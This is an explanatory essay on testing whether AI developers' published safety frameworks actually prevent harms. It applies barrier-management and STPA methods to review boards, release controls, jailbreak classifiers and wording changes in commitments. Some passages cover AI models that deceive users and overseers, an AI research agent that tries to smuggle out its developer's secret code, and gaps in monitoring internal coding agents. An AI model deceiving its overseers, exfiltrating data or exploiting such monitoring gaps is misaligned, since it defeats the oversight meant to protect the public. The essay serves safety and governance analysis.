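# How to check whether an AI developer's written safety commitment does what it is for

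## What written safety commitments are, and how one can exist without working

An AI safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that its developer can no longer control. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. A commitment is a statement in one of these documents that the developer will or will not do something.

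METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which committed them to publish their own frameworks, to state when a risk would become intolerable and, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported, in the extreme case to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Four more companies joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Most such efforts remain voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio,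 Clare and colleagues, 2026), although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of them into law.

### How an if-then commitment works

Commitments in these documents are usually conditional. If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability, then certain protections must be in place. Holden Karnofsky, who set out the idea in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), calls such a capability a tripwire. The scheme is attractive because a developer has to put heavy protections only on the models that need them.

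A complete commitment of this kind has four parts, and OpenAI's treatment of biological weapons, in the passages that METR reproduces, has them all.

- The **capability threshold** is the point at which a model can give meaningful help to a novice, someone with only basic technical training, in creating a known biological or chemical threat.
- The **evaluation** is the test of whether a model has got there. OpenAI runs it on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, because a refusal would hide what the model can do.
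- The **required safeguards** are measures against misuse, plus security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and that a thief could copy.
- The **consequence** is that OpenAI does not release the model until the safeguards have reduced the risk enough. At a higher threshold, it halts further development until it has worked out what adequate safeguards would be.

A fault in one part of a commitment can stop the later parts from working. If testers draw out too little of what the model can do, it will seem to fall below the threshold, and the commitment will require no safeguard. If the safeguard is training the model to refuse dangerous requests, anyone who has the weights may be able to undo that training, as Karnofsky points out in the Carnegie Endowment paper. Even if no prompt can get around the refusals, they may not protect anyone once the weights leak.

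Many frameworks assign part of this process to a review board, a group inside or attached to the developer that assesses risk decisions. Some boards can block a release, while others only advise. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may find a model's safeguards too weak and recommend better ones, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. Google DeepMind's wording appears stronger, because the company releases a model that has reached one of its thresholds only after a governance body has judged the model's safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

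A pause clause is a commitment to stop or delay training or release under stated conditions. Microsoft commits to pausing both development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, until its mitigations are sufficient. G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi, sets a separate condition for each. It restricts deployment if it cannot reach the required level of protection against misuse, and stops developing the model's capabilities further if it cannot reach the required level of security. Developers can also drop such clauses, as Anthropic did with its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026.

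### Presence and function, adherence and adequacy

The easiest way to examine a framework is to check it against a list of what it ought to contain. METR has done this for nine elements across the twelve frameworks. All twelve contain measures against misuse at deployment, some form of accountability and a plan for updates. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting deployment, eight contain conditions for halting development, and seven commit the developer to drawing out a model's full capabilities when testing it.

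METR compiled this tally to show what the industry's policies have in common, and it warns that they differ substantially. The tally is useful for that purpose but a poor guide to how much protection each policy provides. It counts both G42's and NVIDIA's among the eight frameworks with conditions for halting development. G42's ties the halt to a stated failure of security, which gives it a trigger, meaning a condition that is supposed to set the safeguard in motion. NVIDIA's is counted because it refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", but it doesn't specify who decides what is necessary.

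The alternative is to start from a harm and ask what would prevent it. Suppose the harm is the release of a model that can walk a novice through making a pathogen. To prevent it, someone must learn of the test result before the release date, have the authority to stop the release, and use that authority. Blocking the release is then the function a safeguard must perform. A review board that meets monthly and receives the results after launch does not perform it. A company with no board might perform it through a head of security who must sign off on every release and has refused to do so before. A checker working from a list of safeguards would still mark that company down for having no board.

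A second distinction is between adherence, which is whether the developer does what its framework says, and adequacy, which is whether doing so would prevent the harm. A commitment can fail on either one without failing on the other.

A developer can adhere to a commitment that is inadequate. One of xAI's conditions for releasing a model, as quoted by METR, was a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether a model will lie when given a reason to. A model that lies in 45% of the test cases meets this condition, so xAI could keep the commitment with every release and still put out models that routinely deceive their users and overseers. A commitment can also be adequate but not followed. This would happen if a developer's framework required security strong enough to defeat any plausible thief, but its engineers, behind on a deadline, copied the weights to an ordinary server.

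Checking whether a developer has kept its commitment requires records of what it did, while checking whether the commitment is adequate requires an argument about attackers, models and institutions, supported by tests. A developer can improve its record of adherence by promising less, but this may make the commitment less adequate.

### The surgical safety checklist

Surgery has a good example of researchers counting a harm before and after a written safeguard was introduced, first in one setting and then in another. AI has no such example yet. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for operating teams to confirm aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the room. The items include the patient's identity, the site of the operation, antibiotics, expected blood loss, a count of sponges and needles, and an introduction of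 everyone present by name and role.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, one each in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, London, Seattle and Ifakara in Tanzania. They recorded outcomes for one group of patients, introduced the checklist over one week to one month, then recorded outcomes for a second group. A local investigator led the work at each hospital, with the administration's backing. Staff received training and a visit from the principal researchers, and a full-time data collector recorded what happened.

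The Ontario study was much larger but observed care less directly. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and hospitals across the province adopted one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used administrative health records from 101 hospitals to compare surgery in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with surgery in the three months after.

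| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Statistically significant? | Both falls | Neither |

The checklist's wording varied slightly. Of the 92 Ontario hospitals that supplied a copy of their checklist, 79 used a Canadian version and only four used the WHO's own, but the results did not vary much with the version. After June 2010, hospitals across the province reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations.

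One explanation is that the teams didn't really use the checklist. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and a founder of the patient-safety movement, argued in an editorial published with the study that this was probably the case. Where a checklist is compulsory, he wrote, whoever fills in the form will make sure every box is ticked (quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*). Atul Gawande, who helped to develop the checklist and was an author of the 2009 study, made the same case in *When checklists work and when they don’t*. After a similar mandate in Britain, hospitals reported almost universal adoption, but observers found that teams carried out the critical elements in 9% of cases.

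Later evidence makes this plausible. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared video of 45 operations in a Danish hospital with the patients' electronic records. Staff had completed 89% of the checklist's items according to the records, but only 47% according to the video. The teams held the first two of the three checks every time, so anyone asking only whether those checks took place would have found perfect compliance. The study covered a single operating room and counted an item only if someone spoke it aloud, so silent checks were recorded as omissions. However, the staff had consented to being filmed, and knowing about the cameras would tend to improve their behaviour.

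Gawande's other complaint is that three months of data, including many operations that almost nobody dies from (a fifth were on eyes), could not show whether a 9% drop in deaths was real. He is partly right. Urbach and colleagues estimated the odds of death after adoption at 0.91 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. That interval includes a moderate benefit, such as the 18% reduction that Gawande cites from American veterans' hospitals, but excludes the near-halving of deaths reported in 2009. Gawande also says the Ontario programme had no team training. The province did not require formal team training, and nobody standardised what the hospitals did, but 97 of the 101 hospitals told the researchers that they had used some special intervention or educational programme.

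The other possible explanation is a failure of adequacy, meaning that the checklist was never as effective as it looked in 2009. That study had no control group, and people tend to do better work when they know researchers are watching (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room didn't change the result, but every team knew about the project. Their results also give less support to a large effect in places like Ontario. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a change that could have been chance.

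The figures for individual hospitals are even odder. The researchers tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics within the hour before incision. At one hospital, staff performed all six for 94.1% of patients before the checklist was introduced and 94.2% afterwards, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Either something else caused the improvement, or the checklist worked in a way that the six steps don't capture. Leape would favor the second explanation. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), he describes the checklist's real purpose as making everyone in the room feel personally responsible for safety and part of one team, which in an operating room means getting the surgeon to listen. If that is the purpose, a form with 19 boxes is only loosely connected to it.

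*Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, 2019) presents both sides of a dispute that is still unresolved. Haynes and Gawande pointed to Scotland, where deaths after surgery fell by 39% during a carefully supported national programme, with no such change among patients who did not have operations. They also cited South Carolina, where deaths fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a programme of coaching and team training. Urbach and Dimick replied that South Carolina as a whole showed no effect, and that hospitals able to finish such a programme differ from the rest in many other ways. The only published randomised trial, in two hospitals, found fewer complications but no significant drop in deaths, and critics fault it for leaving out patients whose teams did not comply. Haynes and Gawande accept that capable teams are the most likely to make the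 checklist work, but say that these teams need tools too.

On this evidence, a moderate benefit seems likely where hospitals trained and supported their teams, though selection accounts for some unknown part of it. There is little sign of a benefit where hospitals mainly adopted the form. The Ontario figures can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the 98% measured only whether the checklist was present, and nobody measured what the teams did.

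Researchers could have this argument because deaths after surgery are common enough to count. AI developers wrote their frameworks to prevent events that should not happen even once, so a checker cannot wait to measure how often those events occur and must instead check whether the company's work follows the document.

### Decoupling

Organisations often display formal structures that staff ignore in their daily work. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described this pattern in 1977 and called it decoupling. They argued that an organisation sets up many of its offices and procedures because regulators, funders and the public expect them of a respectable organisation of its kind. Having them brings legitimacy, whether or not they help. But these structures often get in the way of the work or conflict with one another, so the organisation keeps them separate from the work. It continues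 to display the structures, staff do what they find practical, and managers avoid inspections that would expose the gap.

This can happen without bad faith. Leape had no doubt that most of the Ontario hospitals thought they were doing the right thing. But they had to report a figure publicly, and nobody checked what lay behind it. Under those conditions, Meyer and Rowan would expect formal procedures to diverge from the actual work.

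Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. Drawing on decades of research into industrial disasters, they object to "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", meaning model audits and documentation that people carry out without working out how these would lead to a safe outcome. They list a safety review without veto power among the hazards for AI companies. They also doubt the value of appointing official critics. Experiments with teams have found that a designated devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues see the dissent as a procedural exercise.

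A case from banking shows how a safeguard can exist without working. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings. The department then changed core assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed. The stress test had given a correct warning, but nothing connected that warning to a decision about the bonds. An AI developer that rewrote a capability threshold because its new model had reached it would be doing much the same as the risk department.

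Kroll and colleagues reason from past accidents and did not measure whether any AI developer's reviews change its decisions, so their criticism does not settle whether safety frameworks work. Calling a practice "unvalidated" means that nobody has shown it works, which is a weaker claim than saying it fails. Kroll and colleagues also reject the concern with hypothetical future systems that motivates much of the frameworks' content, so applying their argument to pause clauses and review boards is an extension they might not welcome.

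They also point out that accidents can happen when every component does what its designers specified, because the components fit together badly. This counts against a simple version of the function test too. For example, a review board might block every unsafe public release, and a pause clause might reliably stop training, while the company's own staff keep using the dangerous model internally under a procedure that neither covers.

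## How to state the harm a commitment should prevent and the steps that prevent it

A gap like that is hard to find from a list of safeguards, because a missing safeguard isn't on the list. It is easier to find by writing down how the harm would come about and looking for the point where something would stop it. Engineers in the oil, chemical and nuclear industries have long analysed their plants this way, and the method needs little adaptation for an AI developer's commitments:

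1. Name the harm, including who causes it and who suffers it.
2. Write out the events that lead to it, in order.
3. Mark the point where the commitment is supposed to interrupt them.
4. State what has to happen there as a verb and an object, such as "block release".
5. Work out who or what must detect the danger, decide and act, and how quickly.
6. Ask what would stop the harm if the developer deleted the commitment, and whether anything the framework doesn't mention could do the same job.

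*Guidance for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (Hauge and Øien, 2016) recommends that Norwegian oil companies work in much the same order, starting with the functions and then moving to the equipment and people that carry them out. The order matters because a checker who starts with the equipment can nearly always think of a use for it, even if it doesn't perform a function that is needed.

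Readers can try out each step on an invented commitment that is close to several real ones: "no model that crosses the biological-weapons threshold is released until a review board confirms the safeguards".

### From a harm to a function

A description of a harm needs to name an attacker, a route and a victim, so a subject area such as "biological weapons" is not enough. For example, a novice gets a publicly released model to talk them through making a known pathogen, and infects people with it. If the attacker is instead a thief who has copied the model's weights, a board that controls releases can't prevent the harm, because the thief doesn't need a release. That harm needs its own analysis, since the same commitment may work well against one attacker and badly against the other.

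For the novice, the events might run as follows.

| Event | What might interrupt it |
|---|---|
| The developer trains a model that can give this help | Leaving dangerous material out of the training data |
| The developer releases the model | A review board that refuses |
| The attacker gets access | Checks on who the customers are |
| The attacker gets useful answers | Training the model to refuse, filters on its answers |
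| The attacker makes the pathogen | Suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen their orders |
| The attacker infects people | Police work, public health measures |

The commitment applies to two of these events. The board would block the release, and the safeguards it reviews would block answers when the attacker starts asking questions. If the filters are weak and the board approves the release anyway, nothing else inside the company would stop the attacker from getting answers, except perhaps a check on new customers.

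Stating the function also exposes a weakness in the wording. Because the commitment's verb is "confirms", a board that approved every set of safeguards it saw would satisfy that wording without ever stopping a release. The board's function is to block the release of any model over the threshold whose safeguards would let a novice get useful answers. To do that, the board needs a standard for how well the safeguards must work, and the commitment doesn't supply one.

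### Barriers, elements and influencing factors

The advice to use a verb and an object comes from *Safety barriers* (Sklet, 2006). Norway's offshore regulator had required oil companies to know which barriers they had and what each one was for, but it had not clearly defined a barrier, and specialists disagreed about what counted as one. Sklet reviewed the definitions then in use and proposed a consistent set. In *Barriers Involved in the Safety Management Systems*, Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2022) found that Sklet's paper was the most cited in their sample of research on safety barriers. The citations are evidence that researchers find the definitions useful, but they don't show that analysts who use them miss fewer faults.

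In Sklet's scheme, a barrier function is a task planned to prevent, control or limit an accident, such as "close flow" or "stop engine". A barrier system performs that function and can combine equipment, software and people. A barrier element is a part of the system that can't perform the function by itself. For example, closing the flow of gas on an oil platform might require a detector, a rule for deciding when a reading is dangerous, and a valve. The detector and the valve are both barrier elements.

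By these definitions, a review board is also an element. Confirming that the board exists checks only one of the five parts needed to block a release. The other four are testers, a report that reaches the board, a rule that gives the board authority over the release, and engineers who keep the model off the public servers until the board agrees.

To keep the analysis manageable, Sklet adds a rule that anything with at most an indirect effect on the accident is a risk influencing factor, not a barrier. Sklet's examples are the competence of an outside checker and the testing of gas detectors. For an AI developer, the equivalents would include training for board members, a good safety culture and the publication of the framework itself. Without such a rule, the concept of a barrier would be too broad. Hauge and Øien report this objection to the Norwegian regulator's later definition, under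 which maintenance, training and audits could all count as barriers because they all make accidents less likely.

It can be hard to tell whether a model evaluation is part of a barrier system or only an influencing factor. Testing whether a model can help make a pathogen doesn't by itself stop anyone from making one. But if the board must see the result and act on it, the test is the detecting part of a barrier system, which fails without it. If nobody has to act on the result, the test is at best an influencing factor, as Silicon Valley Bank's stress test turned out to be. A checker therefore has to find out what the company requires people to do with the result.

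### Detect, decide, act, and in time

Some barriers, such as a firewall between two rooms, work without anyone doing anything, and Sklet calls these passive. Active barriers have to respond to something, and generally need a sensor, a way of deciding and an action. Most safeguards in AI frameworks are active, so they fail if any one of those parts fails or if the whole sequence takes too long.

In the invented commitment, somebody has to find out whether the model has crossed the threshold and how well its safeguards hold up. Both findings have to reach the board in a form it can judge. A one-page summary from the team that wants to launch the model may not be enough.

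The board needs a standard to decide by. "Confirms the safeguards" could mean confirming that the company has installed filters, or that a skilled team spent several weeks trying to get past them and failed. These are very different amounts of protection, yet a company could honestly claim to have kept the commitment under either reading.

Holding the model back is the step that prevents the harm, and the board doesn't do that itself. If any engineer with the right permissions can put a model on the public servers, the board's refusal works only if those engineers follow it. A release system that will not run without the board's approval would enforce the refusal.

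The effect of a delay depends on what the commitment allows while the board has yet to decide. Suppose that testing takes ten days, writing the report takes four, and the board meets every thirty days. A model might then wait 44 days for a decision, although the company had planned to release it after 21. Under the commitment as written, the model waits, and the delay costs the company money. If the wording were "the board may object before release", the company would release the model before the board had met. Sklet reproduces a list of requirements for good barriers, which says that active barriers must be fail-safe, and "not until" is the fail-safe wording. A company that loses weeks on every release will still be tempted to hurry the board or go around it.

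Sklet recommends five attributes for judging how well a barrier performs.

| Attribute | Meaning | Question for the invented commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | How well the barrier does its job when it works | Would the board's standard catch safeguards that a novice could get around? |
| Reliability | Whether it works each time it is needed | Does every model over the threshold reach the board? |
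| Response time | Time from the start of the problem until the function is complete | How long can a dangerous model be available before someone withdraws it? |
| Robustness | Whether it still works under the conditions of the accident | Would the board refuse in the week that a rival launches a better model? |
| Triggering condition | What sets it in motion | Which test result sends a model to the board, and who runs the test? |

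Effectiveness and reliability are easy to confuse. A shutdown valve that closes every time but leaks is fully reliable and only partly effective. A board that meets before every release and applies a lax standard has the same fault, and its attendance records will look excellent. (Engineers usually express reliability as a probability of failure, which is hard to estimate for a board that has made only a few decisions.)

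The triggering condition usually gets too little attention. Sklet distinguishes three kinds of trigger: a departure from normal, such as a gas leak; the start of a particular activity, such as work that needs a permit; and a date on a schedule. The invented commitment relies on a departure from normal, a test result above the threshold. If the testers skip the test or do it badly, the model doesn't go to the board and nobody notices that anything is missing. If every release needed the board's approval, as certain jobs on a platform need a permit, a skipped test would be obvious from the paperwork.

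The commitment also has no trigger after the release, when someone may publish a new way around the filters or the developer may give the model tools that make it more dangerous. A scheduled review, say every three months, would cover some of this. For problems that develop faster, the developer would need a separate procedure for withdrawing a model, with its own detector and its own person in charge.

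### If the developer deleted the commitment

If the developer removed the commitment and changed nothing else, the security team might still refuse to launch a model with weak filters, or a law might forbid it. In either case, the commitment adds little against this harm. It adds a great deal if the board's meeting is the only time anyone compares the filters with a standard.

Whether a protective step is needed can depend on which attackers the commitment is meant to stop. Anthropic put much of its effort to protect its models' weights into limiting how fast data can leave its network, which makes it slow to copy a file that large. Holden Karnofsky, who has worked full-time on the company's framework since January 2025, says that people were confused about what the security standard was for. Some thought it should stop even sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, while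 others thought it excluded such insiders. He believes that Anthropic probably meets the standard that excludes them even without the limits. The limits might still be needed against insiders, so a checker can't judge whether they are necessary until someone has said which attackers the standard covers.

A checker should also ask whether something the framework doesn't mention could do the same job. For example, a security chief with a veto could do the job of a review board. Comparative lawyers call this a functional equivalent, which Michaels (2006), *The Functional Method of Comparative Law*, defines as a different institution that answers the same problem. Tort law, which lets accident victims sue, and accident insurance both compensate people who get hurt. A lawyer who searched for tort law in a country that relied on insurance might wrongly conclude that victims there get nothing. Michaels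 quotes the comparatist Konrad Zweigert, who advised anyone who finds no equivalent abroad to check whether the question was purely functional and whether the search was wide enough. A checker who finds neither a review board nor a security chief with a veto should do the same, and look for a lock in the release system or a cloud company that won't host the model without proof of testing.

Two safeguards that do the same job may not give twice the protection. Norwegian offshore regulations require "sufficient independence between barriers", which, as Hauge and Øien explain, means that a single fault shouldn't be able to disable several important ones. If the board and the security chief both rely on the same test report, one bad test defeats both safeguards. Safeguards that do one job equally well may also differ in other ways. Insurance can compensate victims as tort law does, but may do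 less to deter carelessness. A security chief may block releases as well as any board, but that safeguard may be lost when the chief leaves the company.

### Anthropic's protections against jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a question its developer trained it to refuse. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections against jailbreaks because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed a low risk of helping novices produce chemical and biological weapons. The most visible protection, which would be one line on a checklist, was a set of classifiers, AI systems that screen conversations and block dangerous content.

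Karnofsky's account of what it took is much longer. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, keep them cheap and fast enough to run, and update those systems whenever the classifiers changed. Staff had to deal with customers whose harmless work the classifiers had blocked, and decide on requests for exemptions. They also had to get the other companies that offer Anthropic's models to run the same classifiers under the same rules. Many of the people involved had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. An official responsible for the framework sat in on decisions across the company and met regularly with many departments.

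Most of this work is necessary to "block answers". Even a classifier that detects dangerous questions perfectly doesn't stop an attacker who uses a partner's platform where it isn't running, or who works for a customer with an overly broad exemption. If the classifier blocks too many biology students, pressure to loosen it will grow. A checker who asks only whether the company has a classifier will miss these problems.

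The account also shows a limit of Sklet's rule about indirect effects. The sentence in Anthropic's framework that called for robustness to jailbreaks never blocked an answer itself, so under the rule it is an influencing factor. But Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without something very much like its framework, partly because researchers worked on the classifiers largely in response to it. If he is right, imagining the sentence deleted today is misleading, because the classifiers would keep running for a while. Without the sentence, the company might never have built them, and might let them decay. The question about deletion therefore has to cover what the company would build and maintain over the next year or two, as well as what it has in place now.

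There is reason to be cautious about this claim, because Karnofsky helped invent such frameworks, works for Anthropic, and compares what the company did with what he thinks it would have done otherwise, which nobody can observe. His description of the work is better evidence than his view of what caused it, because he was there for much of the work and has less reason to get it wrong. He also says he is pretty uncertain whether the goal was worth all the energy it took.

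### Hazard analysis of control structures

A single line of events works well for describing a harm with a clear beginning. For harms that build up from many ordinary decisions, safety engineers can use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts start with a loss that people want to avoid, then map what each team, manager and piece of software controls, the instructions they send and the information they get back. They then ask how each instruction could become dangerous, and finally what could cause that.

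Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to an AI agent doing research inside its developer's network, with the theft of secret code as the loss. STPA has a standard list of four ways in which an instruction can be unsafe, and it works well on "block release":

- The board doesn't block an unsafe model.
- The board blocks a release that would have reduced the danger, such as an update with better filters, so that customers go on using the weaker version.
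- The board blocks the model too late, after people have begun using it.
- The board lifts the block too soon, before anyone has tested the repair.

A checker who traces the novice's steps toward a pathogen would probably think of the first and third of these. The other two are easy to miss because in both the board has done what the commitment required.

In one of Mylius's scenarios, a security team detects an attempt to smuggle out data but delays shutting the agent down because the company wants to finish an important piece of research. The team persuades itself that closer monitoring will be enough, and it lacks the authority to overrule the research leadership anyway. Detection works in this scenario, but the decision-making fails. Sklet's term for the missing quality is *robustness*.

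Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used STPA and two related methods on a typical AI company, which they pieced together from published frameworks and other public documents. In the documents they found an authority to pause or restrict a model's use but no named person or team to exercise it, and someone who could widen a model's use but no one who could narrow it. They add that such people may exist without the public knowing. They also found that Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring their internal coding agents after a session ends, so a warning can arrive when the agent's code is already part of the company's software. This can happen even when the monitor and the reviewer both do their jobs, as in the accidents that Kroll and colleagues describe.

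Carlucci and colleagues also describe how safeguards weaken gradually without anyone being at fault. Exceptions to the rules accumulate, staff remove alarms that have never caught anything, and the same number of reviewers have more and more code to check. These changes all tend to reduce protection, so several safeguards weaken together.

Neither analysis shows that any of these failures has happened at a real developer. Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts working from the same documents would plausibly have drawn a different map and found different hazards, and they decline to rank the hazards they found without data from inside a company. The work needn't be prohibitive, though. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Finding these defects earlier would likely have prevented at least four major incidents, although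 the incidents concerned the reliability of Google's services, not AI. For a single clause, a line of events plus STPA's four questions is probably enough. A full analysis makes more sense for a developer, or an auditor with access to its records, who wants to know how a dozen safeguards work together.

### Disputed purposes

All of this assumes that a checker can say what a commitment is for. Michaels raises this difficulty with tort law, which might exist to compensate victims, deter wrongdoing or uphold certain values, and might not do any of these well. Safety frameworks have the same problem. Karnofsky says the original aims were to make developers work urgently on protections, try out practices that regulators could later adopt, and build agreement about the risks. He says a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal, although some people read the pause clauses as promises. A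 commitment could therefore have given regulators a useful model for a law even if it did nothing to stop a novice with a pathogen.

The method tests a commitment against a stated harm, so a checker doesn't need to discover the commitment's true purpose. Whether the commitment would stop a novice from getting help, for example, doesn't depend on what the drafters intended. If a commitment has several purposes, a checker can test it against each one and report each result.

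This gives a good deal of power to whoever picks the harm. A developer could see what its safeguards happen to prevent and then claim that this was the danger all along. Michaels admits that comparative law reasons in a similar circle, from problems to institutions and back, and defends it as a way of interpreting foreign law. That defence doesn't work for someone who has to say whether people are safe. The practical remedy is to write down the harm before looking at the safeguards, and to take it from the developer's own framework where the framework is specific enough. A written statement of the harm would have helped Anthropic's staff in the case of the thief.

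### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

The management consultant Stafford Beer held that "the purpose of a system is what it does", and that there is no point in claiming its purpose is something it constantly fails to do. On this view, if a review board has approved every model for three years, its purpose is to approve models, and it is naive to ask whether it serves to block releases.

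Scott Alexander's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (2025) responds to defences of the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does". One defender says that consultants constantly deal with clients who protect a failing system by restating its purpose, and argues that managers who know the results and carry on have accepted them. Alexander replies that systems fail for many reasons, including that the task is hard. For example, Iran's intelligence service keeps failing to keep Israeli agents out, but anyone predicting what it will do next should assume that it is trying to. He also objects that the slogan lets people pick the effect they like least and call it the purpose. He thinks it is clearer to state a system's purpose and its actual effect separately.

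Alexander's argument is the stronger one for checking commitments. If a safeguard's function is whatever it turns out to do, it can never fail, so that definition is useless for a test. Three years of approvals could come from a board that never refuses or from one that saw only safe models, and a checker has to find out what the board was shown to tell which. But Beer's defenders are right that there should be a limit to excuses. When managers have known for years that a safeguard doesn't work and have left it unchanged, a checker has good reason to stop counting its official purpose in its favour.

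Some of those who wrote to Alexander use the slogan more gently, to look for useful things a system does that nobody planned. The sociologist Robert Merton called these latent functions. A board that has never blocked a release might still make engineers write down their reasons and test more carefully before a meeting. A company that abolished the board for failing to block releases could therefore end up less safe.

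### Named elements are easier to check

The most practical objection is that inspectors can count boards and clauses. Two inspectors will agree on whether a company has a review board, and a regulator can fine a company that doesn't. Whether the board would block a dangerous release is a matter of judgment. Carlucci and colleagues expect analysts to disagree, and a company's lawyers could use that disagreement to challenge a finding against it. A vague duty to "prevent misuse" may therefore bind a developer less than a precise duty to hold a meeting.

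Naming specific measures in a commitment also has drawbacks. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, says the company's security work came to focus on a handful of measures, especially the network limits. He worries that this drew effort away from the dull improvements that make a company more secure in general. He also warns that staff who think a requirement is unreasonable may try to satisfy its wording while neglecting its purpose.

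The offshore industry tries to get both benefits by deriving checkable requirements from functions. Sklet gives the example of a pump that might be required to deliver between 100 and 110 litres of water a minute. Hauge and Øien give an example for people, in which an inspection team must check certain metal samples for corrosion every three months. These requirements are as easy to verify as the existence of a board, but each is included because a function depends on it. For the invented commitment, the requirements might be that the release system will not run without the board's approval, that the board receives the full test report at least ten days before it meets, and that a team from outside the project has tried to get past the filters.

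People can also tick these boxes without doing the work, as the Ontario hospitals may have done even though every item on their checklist had a good reason behind it. The lock on the release system is the hardest of the three to fake, because an inspector can test it by trying to release a model without approval. Regulators who need enforceable requirements should name testable elements like this lock and state the harm each one is meant to stop, so that a company with a better way of stopping it can make its case.

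## What can be judged from published documents

An outsider can work out what a developer has bound itself to do by reading its framework closely, and can find out what the developer has since changed by comparing the framework with an older copy. Outsiders can't test the controls on the developer's release system.

### Reading one commitment

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reprints a commitment from version 1.1 of Meta's framework next to the wording that replaced it. Meta committed that if its evaluations indicated that a model was at the "high" risk threshold, because it gave significant help towards a catastrophic outcome, then "we will not release the frontier AI externally". How much this bound Meta depends on seven things. The rewrites in the table are invented, and some would make the commitment stronger.

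| Part | In Meta's sentence | A possible rewrite | Effect of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | "We" | "Our chief risk officer will block the release" | One person is answerable, and a checker knows whom to ask |
| Obligation strength | "Will not" | "May decide not to" | Meta could release every such model and still keep its word |
| Trigger | Meta's evaluations indicate high risk | "Unless outside testers have ruled out high risk" | Doubt is enough to stop a release, and skipping the tests no longer helps |
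| Scope | External release | "Release, or use by our own staff" | The commitment covers a dangerous model that never leaves the company |
| Consequence | No release | "Add safeguards before release" | The model goes out, and everything depends on the safeguards |
| Escape clause | None in this sentence | "Unless a competitor has released a similar model" | One rival's decision cancels the commitment |
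| Power to revise | Not mentioned in this sentence | "We will give 90 days' public notice of any change" | Meta can't quietly drop the commitment in the week of a launch |

Readers easily miss the clause that lets a developer revise its commitment, because developers usually put it in a different part of the document from the commitment itself. Saving a dated copy also helps. Zhu found nine cases in which a company changed a document's text but kept the same web address or version label, and in two of them the changes were substantive.

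Zhu sorts obligations into four levels of strength. The strongest level covers "must", "will" and "commit to", along with plain present-tense descriptions of what the company does. Next come "intend", "aim" and "expect", then "may", "could" and "consider", and finally recommendations. METR credits all twelve frameworks with accountability, but it defines that element as "intentions to implement" oversight, which is second-level language. Zhu also reads a list after "including" as a promise to cover every item, whereas a developer can drop an item from a list after "for example" without changing the commitment.

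Most of the weaker rewrites resemble changes that developers have actually made. Google DeepMind once set a threshold at AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates, but later changed this to "historical rates", with no number. It also replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function", and changed its promise that safety cases "will" be updated to say that they "may" be. OpenAI added an escape clause that allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without them.

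Meta changed the consequence from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The two versions are closer than those phrases suggest, because the older one also told Meta to reduce the risk to a moderate level, and the newer one adds that a high-risk model stays unreleased unless Meta has "strong additional evidence" that its mitigations withstand attack. Under Zhu's rules, a change that partly strengthens and partly weakens a commitment counts as a weakening. If the commitment is meant to block the release of models whose safeguards a novice could get around, the newer wording might do that about as well, provided that Meta's standard of evidence is high.

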